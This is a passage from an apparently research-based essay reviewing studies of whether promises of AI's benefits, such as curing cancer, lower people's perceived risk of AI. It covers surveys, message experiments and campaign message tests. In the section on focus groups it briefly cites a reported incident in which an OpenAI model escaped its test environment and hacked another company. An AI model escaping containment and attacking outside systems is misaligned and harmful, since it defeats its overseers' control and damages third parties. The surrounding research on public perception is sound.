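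Applied to technology, the process starts when someone hears about cures and decides that AI is good overall. A serious chance of extinction conflicts with that verdict, so she lowers her estimate of the chance. This resembles the affect heuristic, but the verdict doesn't have to involve any feeling. The distinctive prediction is that anything that changes the verdict will also change beliefs about consequences, even a moral argument that doesn't mention them.

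In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) tested that prediction. Some participants read essays arguing that capital punishment is inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays contained no information about its costs or benefits, yet they changed what readers believed about both. Whether executions deter murder is a factual question, and a person could believe without contradiction that executions deter murder and are immoral.

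Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* describes another of their studies, in which 1,567 visitors to a psychology website answered questions about four moral issues, including capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of terrorism suspects. The more immoral people considered a practice in itself, the fewer benefits and the more harm they expected from it. The pattern was stronger among people with firmer moral convictions and among those who considered themselves better informed.

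That survey has the usual weakness that people may condemn forceful interrogation partly because they have concluded that it doesn't work. The essays avoid this problem but don't rule out other explanations. A passionate argument against executions stirs feelings as well as giving a verdict, so the affect heuristic predicts the same result. Group loyalty could also explain it. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning* notes that the findings fit other research on how cultural or political commitments shape people's beliefs.

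Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that the tendency to confuse moral with practical good makes political conflict worse. People have many chances to confuse the two in the debate over AI. Marc Andreessen called the spread of AI a moral obligation, and some of his opponents think that building superintelligence is wrong however low the risk. Readers who accept either view may adjust their estimate of the danger to match, without learning anything about how AI works.

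But if people adjusted all their judgments of a technology to fit one verdict, playing down its benefits should have made it seem riskier, and in the replication it didn't.

### Wishful thinking

Wishful thinking means judging something more likely because one wants it to happen. Suppose a man whose wife has cancer hears that superintelligence could cure her. He now badly wants it to be built and to go well, so he convinces himself that it will.

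This explanation differs from the affect heuristic because it depends on what the listener stands to gain. A promise to cure a listener's wife should lower his estimate of the danger more than a promise to cure an illness nobody he knows has, even if he finds both promises equally admirable. But it explains only half of the inverse relation. It explains why hope would lower perceived risk, but not why people who read about nuclear waste come to see reactors as less useful. That drop in perceived usefulness was the larger effect in the replication.

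Psychologists have mostly tested wishful thinking with packs of cards. In the standard experiment, participants know what share of the cards have a mark. They learn whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, and then guess if the next card will be marked. They predict a marked card much more often when it would win them money.

Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed this research in a meta-analysis, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). They found strong evidence for the card-guessing effect, but little evidence that people inflated the chance of what they wanted when experimenters asked for a probability instead of a guess. Windschitl and colleagues ran five more experiments in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions* (2010) and came to the same conclusion. They suggest that people assess the odds realistically but lean toward the answer they would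 like when they have to say yes or no.

On this evidence, hope might make someone answer "no" when a pollster asks whether AI will wipe out humanity, while barely changing the percentage he would give. But hope may affect estimates about superintelligence more, because nobody can work out the odds as they can with cards. The stakes are also far larger than a few dollars.

Almost everyone would prefer not to die, so people already have a strong motive for wishful thinking about extinction before they hear that AI might cure cancer. The promise of cures adds to their motive to believe that AI is safe, but perhaps not by much.

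### What people mean by "risky"

The last explanation is the least interesting psychologically but may be the most important for interpreting the evidence. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", and so answer both questions with the same overall judgment. A student who lowers her risk rating for nuclear power from 7 to 6 after reading about its advantages may only mean that it is better overall than she had thought, which is a sensible response to what she read.

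If this explanation is right, the risk rating should change while estimates of specific harms stay the same. That is roughly what happened in the German experiment on the AstraZeneca vaccine, where a chart of risks and benefits lowered the vaccine's risk rating but hardly affected how likely people thought blood clots were. The explanation also fits the finding that feelings affect perceived risk more than they affect judgments of frequency.

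Some evidence counts against the explanation that the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit comes from a misunderstanding of "risky". If it did, the relation should be weaker among people who rate both, because they can see that "risky" isn't supposed to cover the benefits as well. But Skagerlund and colleagues found nearly the same item-level correlation whether their Swedish participants rated both or only one.

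Skagerlund and colleagues take this as support for the affect heuristic, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions about individuals from group averages. The test is also insensitive to how people understood the two questions, because they would rate cocaine worse than tea on both regardless.

Wording can't be the full explanation, because Johnson and Tversky's news reports and Efendić's recall task both changed people's estimates of how many people die, and people are unlikely to confuse a number of deaths with an overall verdict. But neither experiment told people about a benefit. So it's still possible that feelings and memories distort beliefs about danger, while praise for a technology mostly changes how people use a word.

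### A listener who hears that AI will cure cancer

The explanations make different predictions about when a promise to cure cancer would lower someone's rating of AI's danger, and by how much.

| Explanation | Why the rating falls | What should change the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | She likes AI more | Any pleasant story about AI should work as well, even one that claims no benefits |
| Recall | Cures come to mind, and disasters don't | Listing AI accidents before answering should remove it |
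| Trust | She thinks better of AI companies | It should disappear if a critic of those companies makes the promise |
| Coherence | She has decided that AI is good | A purely moral argument for AI should work as well |
| Wishful thinking | She wants AI to succeed | It should be larger if someone close to her has cancer |
| Wording | By "risky" she means "bad overall" | Her estimate of the chance of extinction should stay the same |

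The predictions about recall and trust are less certain than they look. People can recall AI accidents but not a case of human extinction, so recall might keep their estimates of extinction risk low whatever they hear about cures. A listener who trusts a critic of the industry may also believe the critic's claims about AI's benefits more readily, which would make her like AI more and therefore think it safer. Several explanations could also be partly right.

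One experiment could distinguish between most of the explanations. Participants would first say whether a close relative had cancer. Researchers would then randomly assign them to hear an AI company's promise about the benefits of AI, the same promise from a critic of the industry, a pleasant story about AI that claims no benefits, a moral argument that doesn't mention consequences, or nothing about AI. Some of those who heard the company's promise would next list AI accidents. Finally, half of each group would rate how risky AI is, and the other half would estimate the percentage chance that it causes human extinction by a stated year.

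The experiment would need close to 6,000 people. In the replication, praise for the benefits lowered risk ratings by an average of 0.62 points, and individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. With that much variation, reliably distinguishing an effect of 0.62 points from one half as large takes nearly 500 people per group, and the experiment would need six groups for each of two questions.

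Researchers with less money could start with the two groups that hear either the company's promise or nothing, and ask each group both questions. If the promise lowered the ratings but not the percentages, people's estimates of the danger would not have changed, so the other five explanations would not be needed to explain a change in those estimates.

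## Surveys of what people think of AI

Surveys about AI can show whether people who expect more good from it also see less danger in it, and how many people expect both good and danger. Like other rating studies, they can't show whether a promise of cures makes anyone feel safer.

### Seventy-one statements about AI

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 Germans about 71 things AI might do or become within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". Each person rated a random 15 of these on how likely they were, how risky they would be for that person, how useful they were, and how positive or negative they were overall. Converted to a scale from −100 to +100, the ratings averaged 35 for risk and −5 for benefit.

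People who thought AI was more useful also tended to think it was less risky. The correlation was −0.64 across people and −0.52 across the 71 statements. The correlation across people is much stronger than the −0.15 to −0.20 for unlawful downloading, perhaps because each person's score is an average over 15 very different developments. Averaging cancels out opinions about particular uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, and leaves mostly the person's attitude to AI in general.

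Older people saw more risk and less benefit, while people who felt able to understand and use AI saw less risk and more benefit. Neither difference explains the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. Controlling for age, with the formula used earlier for trust, weakens the correlation only slightly, from −0.64 to about −0.63, and controlling for confidence with AI gives −0.62.

In the journal version (2025), Brauner and colleagues report that risk and benefit ratings together account for 96.5% of the variation in how positive or negative people found the 71 developments. This could be because people weighed risk against benefit to reach an overall judgment, or because one overall feeling produced all three ratings, as the affect heuristic predicts.

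Brauner and colleagues think the correlation across statements reflects a cognitive bias that makes people play down the benefits of anything they consider risky. But their list has the same problem as the Swedish list that included cocaine and water, because many statements describe an outcome that is obviously good or bad. Participants gave "improves our health" 5 for risk and 31 for benefit, and gave "is misused by criminals" 68 for risk and −27 for benefit. Statements that describe only an ability fit the pattern less well. Self-driving cars scored above the midpoint for both risk (36) and benefit (22), and valuable works of art by AI scored below it for both. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of statements may have produced a spurious correlation.

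That explanation doesn't work for the correlation across people, because each person received statements at random. Someone who happened to get a grim set would report more risk and less benefit, but over 15 statements, chance differences between sets should mostly average out.

### Whether a risk rating is a probability

Participants rated likelihood separately from risk, so the survey can help show whether a risk rating is an estimate of probability. Across the statements, the correlation between likelihood and risk was only 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. Across people it was 0.21, so those who expected more of the developments to happen saw slightly more risk.

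The weak relation between likelihood and risk across statements suggests that people weren't rating probability when they rated risk, but it doesn't settle the question. The list mixes good and bad developments, and a higher chance that AI will improve our health is no reason to call that development riskier. Likelihood and risk might therefore be unrelated across the whole list even if people thought about probability whenever a statement described something harmful. Among the 16 statements that participants disliked most, the published averages for likelihood and risk have a correlation of about 0.35, but with so few statements the true figure could be zero.

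The ratings for "destroys humanity" are better evidence. Participants gave it 42 for risk and rated 27 other statements higher, including AI that writes the news and AI that decides on medical treatments. If they had been rating how bad each development would be, "destroys humanity" should have come first. If they had been rating likelihood, AI that conducts international diplomacy should have scored below 42, because they thought it slightly less likely than AI that destroys humanity, but they gave it 50. Multiplying harm by probability would not produce this order either, since even a modest chance of everyone dying is worse than a biased news article.

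Some participants may not have read the statements closely. The average benefit rating for AI that destroys humanity was −29, higher than the −38 for AI that creates valuable art. The researchers had already removed 254 of the original 1,354 participants for failing an attention check, rushing or not finishing.

### AI researchers and the public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the German public with 119 academic AI researchers, 77 of them in Germany. The AI researchers rated the same statements as less risky (19 against 35) and more beneficial (15 against −5) than the public did. The peer-reviewed version appeared in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

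Both groups showed the inverse relation between perceived benefit and perceived risk. Across statements, the correlation was almost the same for the researchers (−0.53) and the public (−0.52). Across people, it was less than half as strong among the researchers (−0.30) as among the public (−0.64). Squaring the correlations across people shows that differences in perceived benefit statistically account for 41% of the variation in perceived risk among the public but only 9% among the researchers. An AI researcher's enthusiasm about AI's benefits is therefore a weak predictor of how dangerous that researcher thinks AI is.

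Brauner's group recruited a small sample of researchers through their own contacts and by emailing people who had recently published papers. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though, since the plausible range for the researchers' correlation is −0.12 to −0.45. Knowledge of AI might help people judge risk and benefit separately. But the groups also differed in age, sex and profession, so the survey can't show that knowledge was responsible.

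Brauner and colleagues also conclude that risk matters less to the researchers than to the public when they judge AI overall. This is true when comparing people. In a model that predicts each person's overall verdict, risk had a weight of −0.20 for the researchers and −0.36 for the public, while benefit had similar weights (0.62 and 0.70). Researchers who saw more danger in AI were only slightly more negative about it overall. When comparing statements, however, risk had almost the same weight for both groups (−0.48 and −0.50), so the researchers as a group disliked the more dangerous developments about as much as the public did. A listener could therefore easily mistake a researcher's enthusiasm for a low estimate of the danger.

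The researchers thought AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity within ten years, giving it an average likelihood rating of −76, compared with −20 among the public. Yet they gave it an average risk rating of 31, well above the midpoint. Only about 25 of them rated this statement, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they clearly didn't rate the risk as low just because they thought the outcome was unlikely. They may have been rating how bad it would be if it happened.

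### People who expect both

Many people don't fit the inverse relation. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

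The survey is three years old, and the percentages may have changed a lot because AI has advanced so quickly since then. But it shows that roughly half of the people who expected good outcomes still took catastrophe seriously.

Members of the public also often expect AI to be both risky and beneficial. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, with separate questions on risk and benefit. Of the participants, 85.6% expected AI to be at least somewhat risky for society and 75.0% expected it to be at least somewhat beneficial. These figures add up to 160.6%, so at least 60.6% of participants must have given both answers.

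"Somewhat" is a low threshold, though. Only 48.6% chose one of the top two answers for risk, and only 25.5% did for benefit. These two groups might not overlap at all, so the published totals don't show whether anyone expected both large benefits and large risks.

Comparing groups of Americans gives further evidence that the two judgments can move separately. Eom and colleagues divided participants by how much authority they thought science should have. In the group with the most respect for science, 36.6% chose one of the top two answers for benefit, about twice the 18.0% in the group with the least. For risk, the figures were 48.4% and 52.9%, so a large difference in perceived benefit went along with only a small difference in perceived risk. (The comparison is a little circular, because the measure of respect for science includes thinking that science and technology benefit society.)

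Americans over 65 were the least likely age group to choose the top answers for either risk (44.1%) or benefit (20.0%). If one feeling about AI determined both judgments, the age group that saw the least danger should have seen the most benefit. Perhaps many older people expect AI to matter less.

In the same survey, about 36% thought AI could do so much good that failing to build it would be irresponsible, and about 27% thought that building it is wrong however much good it might do. Neither opinion implies a particular estimate of how dangerous AI is.

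A participant who called AI "very risky" might have been thinking about jobs, crashes or fake photographs, so these answers should not be treated as views about extinction. Before answering, participants read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, photo apps that recognize faces, apps that recommend music, medical research and military programs, but nothing that could plausibly end humanity by itself. They also answered almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation brought the extinction argument to a much wider audience.

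### Questions that rule out an answer of "both"

Survey questions can also create an inverse relation between perceived benefit and perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 14,239 people in seven countries wanted governments to regulate AI. They measured perceived risk by asking whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society", on a single scale from 1 ("Always an opportunity") to 7 ("Always a risk").

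Someone who expects AI to cure cancer but also thinks it might kill everyone has no good answer to this question. They would probably choose the middle of the scale, as would someone who thinks AI will make no difference, so two very different views would be recorded as the same answer.

Suppose people answer by comparing the risk with the benefit, each of which they would rate from 1 to 7:

answer = 4 + (risk − benefit)/2

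Suppose a woman would rate AI's risk at 6 and its benefit at 4, and answers 5 on a single question that weighs risk against benefit. She then hears that AI will cure cancer and raises her benefit rating to 6, but still thinks AI is just as dangerous. Her answer to the single question falls to 4. A researcher who treated that answer as a measure of perceived risk would conclude that the promise had made her think AI was safer.

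The same problem affects correlations. If perceived risk and benefit were unrelated and varied equally from person to person, the wording of the combined question would by itself produce a correlation of −0.71 between its answers and perceived benefit. That is stronger than the relation Brauner and colleagues found among Germans.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people nearer the "risk" end of the scale more strongly preferred regulation that puts safety ahead of innovation. This doesn't show whether those people saw more danger in AI or merely expected less benefit from it. The researchers say they used balanced, two-ended scales to avoid pushing people in either direction before the main experiment, but two separate questions could also have achieved this.

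A poll can avoid part of the problem by letting people answer "both". In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed a telephone survey of 1,506 German speakers from June 2023. They estimated that 42% saw developments in AI as a risk, 37% as an opportunity and 21% as both. "Both" was about twice as common among people with a strong interest in AI (28%) as among those with no interest (13%).

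The 21% is far below the 60.6% or more of Americans who called AI at least somewhat risky and at least somewhat beneficial. The difference in question wording probably explains some of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the surveys took place in different countries and more than two years apart. A person who thinks AI is mostly beneficial and somewhat risky would count as seeing both in the American survey, but might just say "opportunity" to a German interviewer.

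Asking for percentages can also force people to trade hopes against fears. The researchers Grace surveyed had to divide 100% among five possible outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who adds ten points to the good outcomes has to take ten points from the others. If the five shares vary equally and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation must be −0.25, even if nobody's hopes affect their fears. Dividing 100% is correct for outcomes that can't happen together, but a cure for cancer could be followed by human extinction, and a survey could ask for the chance of each.

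Asking about risk and benefit separately can still produce a misleading pattern if people answer carelessly. In their 2024 paper, Brauner and colleagues list the risk scale from low-risk to high-risk and the benefit scale from useful to useless. If the scales appeared that way on the screen, a person who always ticked toward the right would rate everything as risky and useless, which would strengthen the inverse relation across people. Their 2025 paper lists the benefit scale in the opposite direction, and with that layout the same habit would partly hide the relation. Researchers can reduce this problem by reversing the scales for a random half of participants.

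### Expected benefits and fear of losing control

To test whether people who are more hopeful about AI give lower estimates of catastrophic risk, a survey would need to measure both in the same people. The German telephone survey came fairly close, because it measured whether people thought AI would make everyday life easier and whether they feared it would become uncontrollable. Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network to estimate how the answers were related. This type of model calculates how probable each answer is given a person's other answers.

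| AI will make everyday life easier | Strongly fear that AI will become uncontrollable | Strongly or somewhat fear it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 64% | 84% |
| Somewhat disagree | 43% | 78% |
| Somewhat agree | 23% | 58% |
| Strongly agree | 23% | 47% |

People who expected AI to be useful were much less afraid of losing control over it. Yet nearly half of those who agreed strongly that AI would make life easier still had some fear of losing control. Strong fear was as common among people who agreed strongly as among those who agreed somewhat.

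The survey also included the belief that AI will bring major benefits in health care, which is closer to what AI's promoters promise. This belief apparently had little to do with fear of losing control. It scored 1.1% on the researchers' index of how much each belief influenced that fear, compared with 41.0% for the belief that AI will make life easier, though the index depends on which beliefs the model connects directly. The fear may depend more on whether people welcome AI into their own lives, but this is a guess.

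In the model, an arrow runs from the belief that AI makes life easier to the fear that it will become uncontrollable, but the survey can't establish that the belief affects the fear. Someone who is frightened of AI may refuse to believe it could be useful, which would be the error Marc Andreessen complains about. Something else, such as how much the person has used AI, could also influence both answers.

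Like a risk rating, fear that AI will become uncontrollable is not an estimate of probability. The German statement doesn't mention extinction, and people could agree with it while thinking of an algorithm that nobody can correct rather than a machine that takes over the world.

Brauner's group has made its survey's raw data public, so researchers could also use it to investigate this. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, so about 230 people should have rated how likely AI is to destroy humanity. A researcher could compare those answers with the same people's average benefit ratings for the other statements they saw. This comparison could reliably detect a correlation of about 0.2 or stronger. The sample would be too small to study the promise of cures specifically, because only about 46 people would have rated both "destroys humanity" and "improves our health".

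The likelihood ratings run from "will not happen" to "will happen" in six steps, so even this analysis couldn't distinguish a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance. Researchers could improve the survey by asking people how much good they expect if AI goes well, then asking them to estimate the chance of extinction as a percentage. Reversing the order for half of the participants would show whether thinking about the benefits changed their estimates.

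## Experiments with messages about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments that come closest to testing whether promises about AI make people less afraid of it. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to check the complaint that warnings of extinction distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. But one group of participants read only good news about AI, and all the groups then answered questions about catastrophe.

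Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's threats to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in content.

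In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes, immediate harms and good outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they answered all of these questions.

### Headlines about extinction

Headlines about extinction made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. These are their effects, compared with reading nothing:

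| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. When they adjust for testing that many, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 remain significant, though the −0.42 comes very close.

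A quarter of a point is about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5. The third experiment also measured AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe, on a scale from 1 to 10. That rating rose by 0.31 points, about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10, and the increase was not significant after the adjustment. So five alarming headlines in a row had a small effect, at least in 2024.

The results gave little support to the distraction argument, since people who read about extinction did not consistently care less about anything else. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as saying that he was wrong about the argument and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out.

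In the first experiment, reading about extinction also made AI seem more capable of immediate harms. The affect heuristic predicts this, because a bad feeling about AI should make every danger from it look larger. But people could also have reasoned that an AI capable of wiping out humanity could presumably put accountants out of work too.

All four groups thought catastrophe was less likely than either immediate harms or benefits. The University of Zurich summed this up in a press release titled *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. *Worries about AI* objects that the ratings don't show this. Some immediate harms have already happened, so it is only sensible to call them more likely, and participants thought a catastrophe would have about as much impact. (It seems odd that they didn't think it would have far more. Perhaps, like the Germans who rated "destroys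 humanity" below AI that writes the news, many of them weren't reading very literally.)

### The group that read good news

Hoes and Gilardi plot the average ratings of the people who read about AI's benefits in the third experiment. But neither the text of their article nor the university's press release gives an estimate of whether reading about benefits changed what those people thought about catastrophe. This is the result that matters most for the question of whether people infer safety from benefits.

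The experiment was large enough to detect an effect like the 0.62-point drop in perceived risk for older technologies. The published p-value implies that the 0.31-point estimate had a standard error of about 0.15 points, so a 0.62-point drop on a scale of the same length would be about four standard errors from zero. The experiment could easily have missed an effect a third of that size.

Anyone could calculate the missing estimate, because the data are publicly available in Harvard Dataverse, but the choice of question would matter. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people's answers mixed likelihood with impact. Good news could raise those answers. Someone who has just read that AI can design drugs might reasonably conclude that it can also design poisons, and might rate its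 capability higher while feeling safer.

The question about likelihood in the next ten years is a better test, though people answer it with a rating, not a probability. The comparison group read nothing, so a difference could come from reading about AI in general rather than about its benefits.

The same data could test for the opposite error, in which fear of AI makes people more pessimistic about its benefits. Participants who read about extinction also rated AI's capability to bring about good outcomes, and their ratings could be compared with those of the group that read nothing. The article's text doesn't report that comparison either.

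No published experiment seems to have paired a promise of cures from AI with a question about the probability of catastrophe. In an experiment that PsyPost describes in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, researchers asked people for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, and had one group talk to a chatbot first. A conversation with a chatbot might change how much somebody likes AI, but it isn't a promise about medicine.

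### Good and bad news about energy

If people judge AI by one overall feeling, good news about one aspect of AI should improve their view of the others. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came close to testing this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, an experiment with 2,142 Americans.

Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% when combined with other policies. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. A third group read neither. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100, and the table shows how much each text changed the average answer.

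| Question | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's impact on your own life | +3.3 | −5.7 |
| AI's impact on your work | −2.3 | −5.7 |
| AI's impact on humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Both texts changed people's opinion of AI's impact on the environment, but only the bad news clearly changed their opinion of its impact on humanity. This resembles the replication of the Oregon experiment, in which texts about risk changed ratings of benefit much more than texts about benefits changed ratings of risk. The bad news also affected people's views of their own lives and work, but those effects disappear in some versions of the analysis.

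The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. The bad news moved opinions about humanity 36% as far as it moved opinions about the environment. If the good news had carried over at the same rate, it would have moved opinions about humanity by about 7 points. The estimate was 1.8 points, give or take about 6, so a true effect of 7 points is just within the margin of error.

Brodeur and colleagues point out that the two texts also differ in scope. The good news was about heating and lighting buildings, while the bad news was about AI in general and mentioned ChatGPT. People who read the good news therefore learned very little about the future of humanity.

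The experiment also did not measure danger separately, because the question about humanity put harm at one end of a single scale and benefit at the other. Higher carbon emissions are themselves bad for humanity, so part of the drop after the bad news could have happened without a feeling spreading from one subject to another.

Brodeur and colleagues suspect that people don't distinguish between kinds of AI, because those who read about efficient buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription (+8.0 points). But the same people didn't expect to use chatbots any more than before, so general enthusiasm for AI is an unconvincing explanation. Whether the text credited a scientist or a news outlet made almost no difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that trust drives these effects, because neither source sells AI.

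Bad news also had a larger effect than good news in an American experiment from May 2024. About 830 people read a mock news article saying that AI would improve medical diagnosis, work, public safety and teaching, and about 880 read one warning of harm in the same areas. Another 1,330 read only a definition of AI. Participants rated AI's future impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The positive article raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the negative one lowered it by 0.80.

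These ratings can't show whether a promise about one thing changes beliefs about a different kind of harm, because the articles and the questions covered the same subjects. The closest test was whether people agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI. The warnings increased agreement by 0.31 points. Promises such as better medicine had no detectable effect compared with reading nothing, but people who read them could have felt safer and still wanted scientists to be careful.

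### Fearful and hopeful warnings

Hope about AI can mean hope that it will do a lot of good, or hope that people will manage to control it. Johanna studied the second kind for a master's dissertation at Oxford, which she summarizes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. Lightspeed Grants paid for the study. Her advice is for people who want to communicate the risks of AI.

She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or no article. All three explained how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful version stopped there, the hopeful version described promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the mixed version went from fear to hope.

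The fearful article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of the people who read the fearful article, 9% rated existential risk at 7, the highest score, compared with 2% of people who read nothing. That article would have raised perceived risk more if readers hadn't also found it less credible.

Johanna also asked how likely a catastrophe was within five years and within ten, and the groups differed in the same way. So a short article can change how likely people say a catastrophe is, as well as how they use the word "risk". One doubt about the experiments on nuclear power was that they might have changed only how people used the word.

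This is not evidence that people infer safety from benefits, however, because news of progress on controlling AI directly concerns the danger. An article that promised cures and didn't mention the control problem might have affected readers quite differently.

She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing her statistical methods. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which also tries to inform the public about these risks, pointed out that she used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the difference in results.

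### Support for regulation

Johanna's results show why support for regulation should not be read as a measure of fear. Of the three articles, the hopeful one produced the lowest perceived risk and, on average, the highest support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The differences in support between the articles were not significant, although all three raised it above the level among people who read nothing. Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work, which matters because people who think regulators are useless have little reason to want more of them, even if they are terrified of AI.

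Support for a six-month pause in developing some kinds of AI was highest after the fearful article, and people who felt more hopeful supported the pause less. The three articles therefore affected support for the two policies differently, although both policies were meant to reduce the same danger.

Promises of benefits have so far done little to reduce support for regulation. In the May 2024 experiment, they had no detectable effect, while warnings raised support by 0.21 points on a 7-point scale. Brodeur and colleagues say in their abstract that positive messages lowered support, but the 4.2-point drop in their table misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a one-tailed test. Average support without any message was 42 on a scale from −100 to +100. Their question was also about environmental rules, which a person might want for AI companies without having thought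 about extinction.

The wording of a question can matter more than any of these messages. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulating AI, polled 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Most of its policy questions set each option against the strongest objection to it. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how the question presented it. Wording doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 59% was for a particular policy, national-security testing of the most capable models.

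The AI Policy Institute also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents could only agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to inflate agreement. It is also hard to tell from the answer how afraid people are. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand could still want an off switch, just as people who don't expect a fire buy extinguishers.

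Willingness to use AI is also a poor measure of perceived danger. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which Chinese internet users considered scenarios about generative AI. People accepted the technology more when they saw it as useful and easy to use, and less when a scenario involved harm to society, ethical conflicts or personal losses, such as the loss of a job or private data. Personal losses reduced acceptance most. Someone who accepts AI because it is useful may think the risk is worth taking without thinking it is any smaller.

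### Message tests by campaigners

Campaigners test messages too, usually to find out which ones will win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, say in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that they want to mobilize the public to demand policies that reduce the risks of AI. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least.

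Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is an ineffective theme for engaging the public. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

The test can't support a conclusion that strong. People had to call one message the least compelling even if all four persuaded them, so the test only ranks the messages against each other. Someone could finish the test convinced that AI might kill everyone and still find a message about her children's safety more moving. The test also didn't measure how dangerous people thought AI was before or after the messages. Less than a year later, Jacob Coxon's post about extinction reached a huge audience, which shows that the subject can get attention, but not that it leads to political action.

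*Effective AI Outreach*, by an advocate for a mass movement on AI safety, describes a much smaller pilot with 100 people, in which short explanations raised both concern and support for regulation. An advocate who hopes to show that outreach works may be biased in measuring it, and 100 people are too few to show much about which explanations work best.

The consulting firm Engagious tested both an optimistic case for AI and a worried one. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The firm was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and its summary doesn't name a client.

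In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious credits the story with making catastrophe seem plausible. But it also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and the people in the second round may simply have reacted differently from those in the first.

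Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This is further reason not to treat support for regulation as a sign of fear. The policies included limits on chip exports and more local say over data centers, which people can want for reasons unrelated to extinction.

The optimistic script promised rapidly improving health and longevity, more food and a stronger economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims. A promise can hardly reassure people who don't believe it, so people may be less likely to infer that AI is safe from the grandest claims about its benefits than from modest ones they find credible. Focus groups are too small and informal to establish this, though, and a firm looking for the best case for safety rules has little reason to make the opposing script persuasive.

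## Ways of presenting risks and benefits that might keep them apart

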